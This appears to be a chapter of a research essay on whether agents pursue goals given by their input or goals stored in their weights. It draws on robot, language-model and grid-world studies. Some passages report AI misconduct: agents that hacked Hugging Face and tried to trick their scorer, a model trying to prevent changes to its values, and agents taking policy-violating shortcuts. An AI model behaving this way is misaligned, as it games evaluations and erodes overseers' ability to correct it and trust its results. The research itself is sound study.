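Brown and Young's agents had no cards, so applying their results to a goal-conditioned agent is an inference. The inference is weakest where the stored preference would compete with the card. An agent that moved on from the blue diamond to the red cross, in mazes without distractors, never met a blue diamond again in training, so its old preference never lowered its reward and nothing removed it. The card robot faces all three objects in every episode. If it trained on red objects first and on cards later, going to red under a blue card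 would immediately lower its reward. This fits Brown and Young's model, in which training lowers the value of a distractor's features when the distractor is present.

But the preference doesn't have to disappear for the robot to succeed. Suppose that the value of an object $o$ under card $g$ is the sum of a stored part and a part that depends on the card:

$$v(o \mid g) = b(o) + m(o, g).$$

Let $b$ be 1 for the red object and 0 for the others, and let $m$ be 6 for the object named on the card and 0 otherwise. If the robot chooses among the three objects with probabilities proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v = b + m$, it goes to the named object at least 99% of the time, whichever object that is. With a blank card, $m$ is 0 for all three objects, so the robot goes to the red one with probability $e/(e+2)$, or about 58%.

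This calculation assumes that the card's influence adds to the stored preference. A network could combine them differently. For example, the card might switch on the whole tendency to approach objects, and then a blank card might leave the robot standing still. None of the experiments described here measured how a goal-conditioned agent learns to combine the two. Brown and Young's mazes would be a good place to test this, by training an agent on one object, teaching it to follow cards, and then repeating the 276 pairings with the card blank.

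## Do robots and language models carry goals that their instructions did not name?

A card robot with a leftover attraction to red appears to follow its cards until someone gives it a blank one. Robotics researchers have run a similar test on vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of an arm doing particular tasks. Many of the tests use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove or a bottle of salad dressing in a basket.

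*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the success rates, in percent, of three of these models with and without their instructions.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | yes | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | no | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0 | yes | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | no | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
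| π0.5 | yes | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | no | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

LIBERO's four groups of tasks differ in how much a robot can infer about its task from the scene. Each Object task has its own set of objects around the target, so a robot can tell from the picture what to pick up. The Spatial tasks share one goal and differ only in where the objects are at the start, and the Long tasks have several steps. The ten Goal tasks all take place in the same scene, so a robot can tell them apart only by the instruction.

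OpenVLA-OFT does as well on the Object tasks without an instruction as with one, but its success on the Goal tasks falls to 10%, the rate we would expect if it did the same one of ten tasks every time. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that when they gave the model gibberish or no text in the Goal scene, it carried out one default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the stove.

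Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, had already found that OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs an instruction for the Object tasks. (They report its only large drop on the Long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% in the table.) They began to suspect this when rewording the instructions lowered the model's overall success only from 97.1% to 81.5%. A drop that small could mean that the model understands the reworded instructions or that it ignores instructions altogether. The same ambiguity affects newer results. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a more recent model, ABot-M0, succeeded in 1,289 of 1,537 trials with reworded instructions (83.9%), and cautions that this doesn't show that the model understands all variations in language.

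### Setting the instruction against the scene

Swapping the instruction is more revealing than blanking it, because the robot can then do the wrong task competently. Xie and Alanwar kept the scene fixed and told the robot to do a different task that was possible there. In the Goal scene, OpenVLA-OFT did the newly named task 97% of the time. In the Object scenes, it did so at most 1% of the time, and did the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of episodes. A single network trained on all four groups did the newly named task 98% of the time in the Goal scene and 0% in the Object scenes, so the same weights can follow the instruction in one scene and ignore it in another.

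π0.5 was just as obedient in the Goal scene. In the Object scenes, it did the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. Unlike OpenVLA-OFT, it had kept some sensitivity to instructions that it hadn't needed in training, but not enough to follow them reliably.

These results fit the conditional entropy argument that a robot has little reason to use an instruction it can infer from the scene. But that argument did not hold in another of Xie and Alanwar's experiments. They trained OpenVLA on the Goal tasks with a coloured square in a corner of every image from the outside camera, with a different colour for each task. The square identified the task, so the instruction added no information during training. Yet the model carried out a conflicting instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model trained without the squares. When the instruction was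 unreadable, the model trained with the squares did the task that matched the square only 7% to 8% of the time.

Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the base model could already read instructions. That ability fitted the training data well enough, so training never taught it to use the squares. A room that gives the goal away thus makes it possible for the card robot to ignore its card, but whether it does so also depends on what it could do beforehand. (This was a small visual cue and a short stretch of further training, so a more prominent cue might have won.)

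Fang and colleagues used a harder test. They wrote 50 new, feasible tasks for existing LIBERO scenes. These tasks were rare or absent in the models' training data. For each attempt, they checked whether the robot did the new task or the one it had learned in that scene.

| Model | Touches the instructed object | Completes the instructed task | Completes the habitual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
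| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some of these failures come from a lack of skill, since the robots often touched the right object without completing the task. But lack of skill doesn't explain why they so often completed a different task. When told to do something new, π0 completes the habitual task nearly five times as often as the instructed one. It also does badly when the instruction is blank, but this may be because blank text disrupts it rather than because it depends on being told what to do.

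Fang and colleagues also removed the habitual object from some of these scenes. On average, the share of attempts in which the robot touched the instructed object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. So the instruction had been influencing the robot all along, but the robot's stronger attraction to the habitual object had hidden the effect.

The sum of a stored preference and a preference that depends on the card reproduces this pattern. Suppose the card robot's stored value for red is 3, the card adds 2 to the named object, and the robot again chooses with probabilities proportional to $e^v$. With a blue card, it goes to blue with probability

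$$\frac{e^2}{e^3+e^2+1} \approx 0.26.$$

Without the red object, the probability of reaching blue is $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$. A robot that ignored the card would also reach blue more often with fewer objects to choose from, so a useful comparison is to remove the green object instead. In this example, that raises the probability only to 0.27.

### Is the habitual task a goal or a reflex?

A robot that puts salad dressing in a basket after being told to do something else may have a stored goal of getting the dressing there. Or the scene may trigger a practised movement that the robot completes regardless of the result.

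Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, give several reasons to suspect that the robot arm acts by reflex. When they took away the salad dressing, the arm still reached for its usual place and tried to grasp it. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup. Replacing the instruction with random letters produced nearly the same movement as before. When they moved the target object, the arm tended to go to the old position. OpenVLA and π0 always failed when the object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 coped with moves of up to about 0.4. The model they tested on combined instructions could put the bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

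The movements are not simply recordings, though. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, success fell to nearly zero, so the models were using what they saw. (Black images are also unfamiliar, which could disrupt a network for other reasons.)

Fang and colleagues' trials with a real robot arm are better evidence of something more flexible than a fixed movement. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and at most one demonstration of each alternative, then varied the positions of the objects. When told to handle a cube that was new to it, the robot failed in five of ten trials, and in four of those five it did what it had practised instead. A fixed movement towards one place would probably have missed its object in some of these trials. But ten trials are few, and finding an object in various places is only a small part of pursuing a goal.

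A sharper test would begin the episode with the salad dressing already in the basket. If the robot has a stored goal of getting it there, that goal would already be met, but a reflex would still send the arm to where the bottle usually stands. The experimenter could also knock the bottle out of the gripper halfway to the basket. A robot pursuing the goal should go back for the bottle if it can, while a reflex would carry the empty gripper to the basket. Both tests should be judged by what the arm attempts, because a clumsy robot with a real goal may also fail.

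The same doubt applies when a model does follow its instruction. When Fei and colleagues changed the arm's starting pose, success on ordinary tasks with ordinary instructions fell from 97.1% to 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 94.2% to 6.6% for π0. If these models can't approach the instructed object from a new direction, they may be following instructions by repeating practised movements that the text helps to select.

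Even if the habitual tasks are goals, the robot doesn't carry one stored goal into every scene. OpenVLA-OFT does a different habitual task in each Object scene. Its weights seem to contain a rule like "do what this scene usually calls for", which gets the task from the scene as a pointer objective gets it from the card. The default task in the Goal scene comes closer to a stored goal, but the robot rarely does it when clearly instructed to do something else.

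### Making the instruction count for more

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to exaggerate whatever difference the instruction makes. At each step, they predict one movement from the image and the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and another from the image alone, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. The robot then makes the movement

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Suppose the image alone would move the arm 10 cm to the left, and adding the instruction reduces this to 6 cm. The instruction therefore shifts the movement 4 cm to the right. Setting $\omega = 3$ triples that shift to 12 cm, so the arm moves 2 cm to the right.

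With a separately trained network for the image-only prediction, this raised π0.5's success on the new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%, since the method can't amplify an effect that is barely there. Setting $\omega$ too high made the movements less accurate. A common way to get both predictions from one network is to delete instructions at random during training. On the new Spatial tasks, this lowered the rate at which π0.5 touched the right object from 39.3% to 9.5%, presumably because it trained the robot to act without instructions.

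More varied demonstrations helped a great deal. Fang and colleagues tested π0.5 on four alternative tasks with the real arm, ten times each. The model had trained on 20 demonstrations of each habitual task. It succeeded in 3 of the 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternative tasks, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two. Adding their method raised these totals to 8, 20 and 30. The sample is small, but it fits the grid-world results, in which a small share of distinguishing situations removed much of a proxy's influence.

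A remedy can also improve LIBERO scores without making a robot better at following instructions. In one test, *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". With a method called residual affordance steering, π0 succeeded in 62.5% of episodes on average, including 96.2% on the Object tasks but only 5.4% on the Goal tasks. LIBERO counts the habitual task as a success in this test, even though the command did not specify it.

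### Gopher's questions and InstructGPT's advice

A language model receives both its goal input and most of its information about the situation as text, which makes it harder to say what the input specified. If the model does something it wasn't asked to do, it may have a stored goal, but it may also have misread its instructions or picked up a goal from the way developers graded its answers in training. A goal learned from grading would also be in the weights, but it would resemble the card robot's goal of hearing the bell, in that the model would follow instructions because this usually earns a good grade.

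In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave early examples of language models that seemed to pursue the wrong goal. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to evaluate expressions such as $j + o - 6$ by first asking the user for the unknown values. The prompt told it to give the result once it knew all the variables, and included ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher could also handle one or three unknowns, but when asked for 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

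However, this goal probably came from the prompt. Gopher's input contained an instruction and a set of examples that supported different readings. The examples all fitted the rule "ask first", and Gopher's behaviour fitted them better than it fitted the instruction. Shah and colleagues' definition allows for this, because it requires only competent behaviour that fits some other goal, not a representation of that goal inside the model. This case is therefore clearer evidence of a misread input than of a stored goal.

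Their other example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculated that training had included few harmful questions, so the goal "provide an informative answer" had worked as well there as the intended one. But they doubted that the example counts, because the people grading the answers had been told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, InstructGPT had learned what the grading rewarded.

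InstructGPT followed the user's instruction and had no reason to refuse, much as the card robot that drives through a vase has no preference for avoiding it beyond what is on its cards. InstructGPT is therefore a poor example of a model whose stored goal competes with its instructions.

### Drifting away from an assigned goal

A language-model agent works in many steps, and its earlier messages and actions become part of the text it reads. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether such agents gradually abandon their assigned goal. The agent managed a simulated investment portfolio, and its system prompt, the standing instruction from whoever deploys it, was either to maximize profits or to minimize emissions. The agent then received news stories and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no order to switch.

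The drift score was the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks without this pressure minus the share with it, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. With a simple prompt, the scores of four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore the other goal entirely, greatly reduced the drift.

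The agents drifted more easily towards low emissions than towards profits, which might indicate a stored preference. But Arike and colleagues note that the messages for each side may not have been equally persuasive. They also noticed while designing the experiment that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, the qualities that developers train for. This is better evidence of a preference stored in the weights, although an agent might also read such an appeal as information about what its employer really wants.

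In another experiment, the agent had a temporary goal that it later had to drop. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps with the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought stocks that violated its final goal in 240 runs. To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token. This caused much less drift, so distance from the instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsensical replies. This suggests that agents copy patterns in their own past behaviour, but most of the relevant correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

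Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment task with newer models and found almost no drift under pressure over 30 steps, except in GPT-4o mini. They then let the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had held to the goal on their own, mostly continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

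The pressure and the assigned goal were the same in both cases and only the transcript differed, so the drift came from the input, not from a goal in the newer models' weights. The card robot would drift in a similar way if it came to rely on tyre tracks left by an earlier robot with a different card.

A further test changed the goal in the system prompt from profits to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts usually switched. The models that kept pursuing profits had acquired that goal from the earlier instruction, but an observer who saw only the last ten steps might conclude that it was a stored goal.

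Some apparent drift disappeared when Menon and colleagues clarified the prompt, which hadn't explicitly told agents that the budget included stocks they already owned. With this added, GPT-5-mini went from following its goal imperfectly to following it consistently. They allow that the model may have been unsure what the original prompt meant, or may have read it in a way that suited preferences it already had.

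### Preferences that training left behind

The drift experiments used goals from prompts, and Arike and colleagues say they didn't study goals from training. A model with a stored preference should give up some instructions more readily than their opposites. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports this for three models and three pairs of values. Coding agents readily abandoned instructions that opposed security or privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon security or privacy. Copying from the transcript can strengthen such a tendency, and violations did tend to increase over time, but copying alone doesn't explain why the agents favoured one side.

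The preference could still be part of how the agents interpret instructions. A programmer told to put convenience first might reasonably assume that her employer doesn't want the passwords published. People generally want software agents to have a standing concern for security, just as they want a robot to avoid vases. But they didn't name that concern in the instruction, and in the study it could override the instruction. Somebody could exploit it by adding a code comment that describes a made-up security problem.

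Marks and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer case. They deliberately trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and it still acted as an assistant. This shows that one network can store an objective and also follow ordinary instructions, though the result may not apply to models that weren't deliberately given such an objective.

For a preference that nobody deliberately planted as a hidden objective, Arike and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which a model sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values although no prompt told it to. Such a model resembles agent A guarding its card, except that training, not a card, supplied what it protects. A misread instruction is a less natural explanation here than in the investment task. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) followed this up by asking why some models do this and others don't. The variation matters,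 because if every trained assistant behaved this way, the behaviour would look like a general result of learning to follow instructions. (Whether such a model would deceive its developers depends on further conditions, such as caring about what happens after training.)

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), however, found that the preferences expressed by a range of recent language models consistently failed to act as incentives for their behaviour. If so, a questionnaire can reveal a preference that never affects whether a model follows an instruction, much as the card robot might rate red highest and still follow its card. The study didn't include the newest frontier models, which were too expensive to test, and other preferences or situations might give a different result.

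### Agents that studied their own scoring

An agent can also break rules to achieve the goal it was given. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) offered language-model agents shortcuts that would help with their task but violate a policy. The agents rarely took them. Making the shortcut more useful, or indispensable, increased violations more than raising the stakes of the task or telling the agent that its existence was at risk. We would expect this if the violations were a means to the assigned goal. If the agents had a stored goal of self-preservation, we would expect the threat to have had a larger effect. The study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user's interests.

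An incident in 2026 is harder to interpret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a group of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. The agents looked for ways to trick the automated system that scored their answers, and the attack became part of their research into how that system worked. OpenAI had earlier explained the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

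On either account, the agents were trying to get a better result in the test, not something unrelated such as money. A misunderstanding of the instruction could explain part of this behavior, if the agents took "solve the problem" to permit any means. That explanation is less convincing for the attempts to get false answers accepted, which wouldn't solve the problem under any ordinary reading.

A goal learned from grading fits those attempts better. If training rewarded whatever the scoring system accepted, it could have produced agents that care about acceptance and treat the assigned problem as one way to get it, as the card robot might care only about the bell. But the agents may have had no such goal before the test began. Their task was to pass it, and cheating is the only way to pass when the problem is impossible. *Instrumental Choices* found more violations when the shortcut was necessary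 in this way.

The investigation can't settle which explanation is right. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation's scope to a single week. The investigators also relied on AI models to analyse the records, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called that analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. Before publishing its findings, METR had called for investigations into what motives drive such behaviour and how training produces them, with outside researchers able to run the models and examine the training data. Those researchers could, for example, give the same agents difficult but solvable problems. Agents that had cheated only because they couldn't pass otherwise should then mostly do the work, while agents that care only about the score should keep studying the scoring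 system whenever that looks easier.

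## How could one tell a goal given by the input from one stored in the weights?

Suppose an experimenter receives a card robot that someone else trained. It has a perfect record in ordinary rooms, so she starts with cards it can't follow in the usual way.

### Blank, absent and unfamiliar colours

She first gives the robot a blank card in many rooms, with the objects in different places. If the robot goes to the red object nearly every time, it isn't using a rule about the room, such as "go to the nearest object". But red could be its best guess if it was the most common colour on the training cards. If the colours were equally common, this explanation fails. She could also train a second robot in the same way but with mostly blue cards, and see whether it goes to the blue object when the card is blank.

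A robot that stands still with a blank card may still have a stored goal. It may need a non-blank card to start moving, or its stored goal may concern something that isn't in the room, such as a bell.

Next, she gives it a blue card in a room without a blue object. If it searches the room and passes the red object several times without stopping, that is good evidence that it is pursuing the goal given by the card. If it goes straight to red, it may have a stored goal of reaching red, or it may have picked the colour most similar to blue. She can test which by removing each colour in turn and giving the robot the card for the missing colour. If it has a stored goal of reaching red, it should go to red both when blue is missing and when green is missing. If it goes to green when blue is missing and to blue when green is missing, similarity is the better explanation.

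Finally, she uses a colour that never appeared on a training card. If the robot goes to the orange object when its card reads "orange", it probably uses one rule for every card, but it could still have a weak stored goal that the card outweighs. If it goes to red instead, it may have a stored goal of reaching red, but it also may not have learned the word, or its network may encode orange as a kind of red. A turquoise card would help, because a robot that confuses similar colours should go to blue or green, while one with a stored goal of reaching red should go to red again.

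An observer could mistake the effect of a goal input for a stored goal. The agent in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) headed for the closest region whose internal representation resembled that of its goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. It also often detoured into a patch that had the same representation as the goal, as if it had a stored goal of visiting the patch. The attraction depended on the goal input, so a goal with a different representation should remove it.

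### What stays the same when the card changes

The experimenter can make this comparison systematic if the robot has a value function $V(s, g)$, which estimates future reward. She splits it into a part that is the same for every card and a part that changes with the card:

$$V(s,g) = b(s) + m(s,g), \qquad b(s) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{g} V(s,g).$$

The shared part $b$ is the average over the three cards, and $m$ is what remains. For example, suppose the three objects are in a locked room and the robot needs a key to get in.

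| Situation | $V$, red card | $V$, blue card | $V$, green card | Shared part $b$ | Remainder $m$ (red, blue, green) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, holding the key | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Inside, beside the red object | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.2, −0.1, −0.1 |

The remainder shows that being beside the red object is worth more when the card is red, as it should be. The shared part is equally high for holding the key and for being beside the red object, but this isn't evidence of a stored goal in either case. The robot needs the key for every card, and when it is beside the red object it is already in the room, which is valuable even if the card is blue.

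The split also depends on how the experimenter averages across the cards. If half the cards were red, the shared part for the place beside the red object would rise to 0.85, even though the robot hadn't changed. A value function also doesn't always match behaviour. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the critic's estimates and the actor's moves followed different proxies. The experimenter should therefore also compare where the robot goes when it is given each card.

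In a small enough world, one can make that comparison for every goal and every starting position. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents to reach any cell of a grid, then drew a map for each goal with an arrow from every cell to the one the agent would enter next. Following the arrows always leads to the goal, to a cell where the agent gets stuck, or to a loop. In 54% of the 7,760 maps, at least half the cells led to a single wrong cell or loop, and fewer led to the goal.

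Such a trap resembles a stored goal because the agent goes there instead of where its input directs it, but a strong stored goal should produce the same trap for every goal input. One of Dash's agents ended up in a trap from most cells of the grid when the goal was cell (4, 3), but reached the goal from every cell when it was (3, 4), which is diagonally adjacent. An error in the value estimates for one goal explains this better than a stored goal does. These agents had trained for only 500 episodes, and those in the main setting reached their goals less than half the time, so many of their failures probably reflect a lack of skill.

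### Keys that open nothing

The main risk in looking for stored goals is mistaking a means for a goal, as the locked room shows. If the robot values a situation with every card, that situation may only be a common means to the goals on the cards. An experimenter can test this by making the situation useless and seeing whether the robot still prefers it. For example, if the experimenter leaves the door open, a robot that values the key only as a means should walk past the key. The model case is Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests, in which the agent went on collecting keys that it had no chests for.

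Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran this test on OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, which had to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. It made few unnecessary moves, but 75% of them took it towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% when the same grid had no key.

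Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association. That would be something like a weak stored goal. However, the prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors, and the model may have taken this as a hint to use the key. To test this, the experimenter could call the key a "blicket" and keep its function the same. If the model then ignored blickets that opened nothing, its associations with keys would be the likely reason it had collected them before. If it still collected blickets, the explanation in the prompt would be the more likely reason.

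The test also requires that the agent knows the key is useless. An agent that mistakenly thinks there is still a locked door ahead will fetch the key to open it, even if it doesn't value keys for their own sake. Arghal and colleagues found signs of such mistaken beliefs in grids without keys. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. Some of these must match by chance, since there are only four possible moves, but the result suggests that a wrong move isn't always evidence of a different goal.

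### Measuring goal-directedness

The tests so far require someone to guess what the stored goal might be. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, 2024) proposed a general measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, that makes this guess explicit. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what the system does.

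The calculation starts with a candidate utility function $U$. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, it finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies describe agents that pursue $U$ with different levels of skill. The measure picks the policy that best predicts the real one, $\pi$, and compares its predictions with random guessing. For a single choice among $k$ actions, this gives

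$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right].$$

In their example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and one that goes there 80% of the time scores 0.19.

The card robot's score depends on which utilities are candidates. Suppose it chooses among the three objects and each card is equally likely. Suppose also that the candidate utilities depend only on which object it reaches. A robot that always follows the card reaches each object a third of the time, so no such utility predicts its choices better than chance, and it scores 0. A robot that always goes to red scores $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. If the utilities may also depend on the card, both robots score 1.10. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about agents that take instructions,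 whose goal-directedness "can only be fully appreciated by including the instruction" among the variables that the utility depends on.

The difference between the two scores therefore distinguishes a perfect card-follower from a robot that always goes to red, but it detects weak stored goals poorly. Suppose a robot goes to red regardless of its card in 10% of episodes and otherwise follows the card. It scores about 0.88 when the utility may depend on the card, and only 0.01 when the utility may depend only on the object. In ordinary episodes, the card explains nearly everything this robot does. Giving it a blank card would reveal its tendency to go to red much faster.

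MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system can get a misleadingly low score if nobody measures the variable its goal concerns. An experimenter who leaves the bell off the list of variables will not find a goal of hearing it. Listing too many variables doesn't help either, because any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for a utility defined over its own actions, which is a trivial objective like the calculator's.

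They also prove a theorem that formalizes the problem with keys. If a set of decisions affects a later outcome only through some intermediate variable, the decisions score at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome. For example, if the robot's early moves affect whether it gets into the room only through whether it has the key, those moves score at least as high for having the key as for getting in. The measure therefore can't distinguish a means from an end in that situation, and telling them apart still requires a test with the door open, where the robot can get in without the key.

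According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt and others (2025) later proposed a measure that accounts for an agent's capabilities, so that a clumsy agent isn't mistaken for one without a goal. Bellot and others (2025) proved that there are limits to what we can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour when its picture of the world is inaccurate or its situation changes.

### A model of the world without a goal

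Behaviour can reveal other things about an agent more reliably than its goals. Inferring a goal from behaviour usually requires knowing how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead takes an agent's goals as given and proves that, if the agent is good enough at varied goals, we can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

Suppose the robot slips with some probability each time it crosses a wet patch. We don't know the probability, so we give it an either-or goal: turn left first and then slip at most $k$ times in ten crossings, or turn right first and then slip more than $k$ times. A competent robot picks the more likely option. If it slips 30% of the time, the chance of at most two slips is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%, so it should turn right when $k$ is 2 and left when $k$ is 3. We can learn from where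 it switches that it slips roughly three times in ten, without watching it cross the patch.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules don't change over time. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and doesn't choose randomly. For every goal made of up to $n$ successive subgoals, including either-or combinations, it succeeds with at least $1 - \delta$ times the highest achievable probability. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the choices of such an agent determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

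$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.07 when $n = 101$ and at most 0.035 when $n = 401$. In the experiments, agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about success, but the estimates were still accurate on average.

The theorem doesn't apply to the card robot as described, because the robot's three goals have only one step each and the bound requires $n$ to be greater than 1. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that care only about the immediate result of an action don't need a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that choose randomly and to environments that agents can't fully observe. For agents that choose randomly, the error still shrinks to zero as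 the goals get deeper, provided $\delta$ is below one half.

None of this implies a stored goal. The proof always gives the agent a goal and examines how the agent pursues it, so it doesn't test what the agent does without one. If two agents responded identically to every goal in the proof, we would extract the same world model from both, even if one stood still and the other drove to the red object when the goal input was blank. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

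If an agent is competent, a stored goal that competes with the input can't reduce its chance of success by more than the fraction $\delta$ on any goal the theorem covers. But this limit doesn't rule out a robot that follows each card in order to hear the bell, because that stored goal doesn't reduce its success. If such a robot were also competent at long sequences of subgoals, its policy would contain an accurate model of the world, which it could use to pursue the bell as well as to follow the card.

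### Swapping the goal inside the network

An experimenter who can change the network's activations has a more direct test. She runs the robot twice in the same room from the same position, once with a red card and once with a blue one. She then repeats the blue run, but replaces only the activations that she thinks encode the colour with those from the red run. If the robot now drives to the red object, those activations carry the goal from the card to the robot's movements.

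Suppose the robot drives to red in only 80% of these swapped runs and to blue in the rest. The runs that end at blue could be due to a stored goal, or to activations encoding the card that she failed to swap. She should also do the swap in the other direction. If the robot still goes to red in 20% of those runs, the swap is probably incomplete. If it almost never does, its tendency to go to blue doesn't depend on the card, which makes a stored goal more likely.

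However, a complete swap doesn't rule out a stored goal in the robot. Swapping changes only what differs between the two runs, and a stored goal would be present in both. To look for one, she would have to combine the swap with one of the earlier tests, for example by copying in activations from a run with a blank card.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did an early study of this kind on Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, which had been trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner. The agent had no goal input, but the cheese in its picture of the maze played a similar role. In about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict where it would go with 82% accuracy, while always guessing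 the cheese would have been right 71% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps to it. They concluded that the agent had several goals and that the situation determined which one it pursued.

About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. (A channel here is a grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze.) Replacing these channels' activations with ones from another maze sometimes changed the agent's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. The move changed in 40% of mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Even if the channels fully controlled the move, the first figure would be below 100%, because cheese in a new place often requires the same move. The 11%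 shows that the channels also carried something other than the position of the cheese.

They could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, as we would expect if the agent's weights stored a tendency to go to that corner. But moving the real cheese redirected the agent better than editing all 11 channels did, so part of the agent's resistance to the edits came from circuits that they hadn't found.

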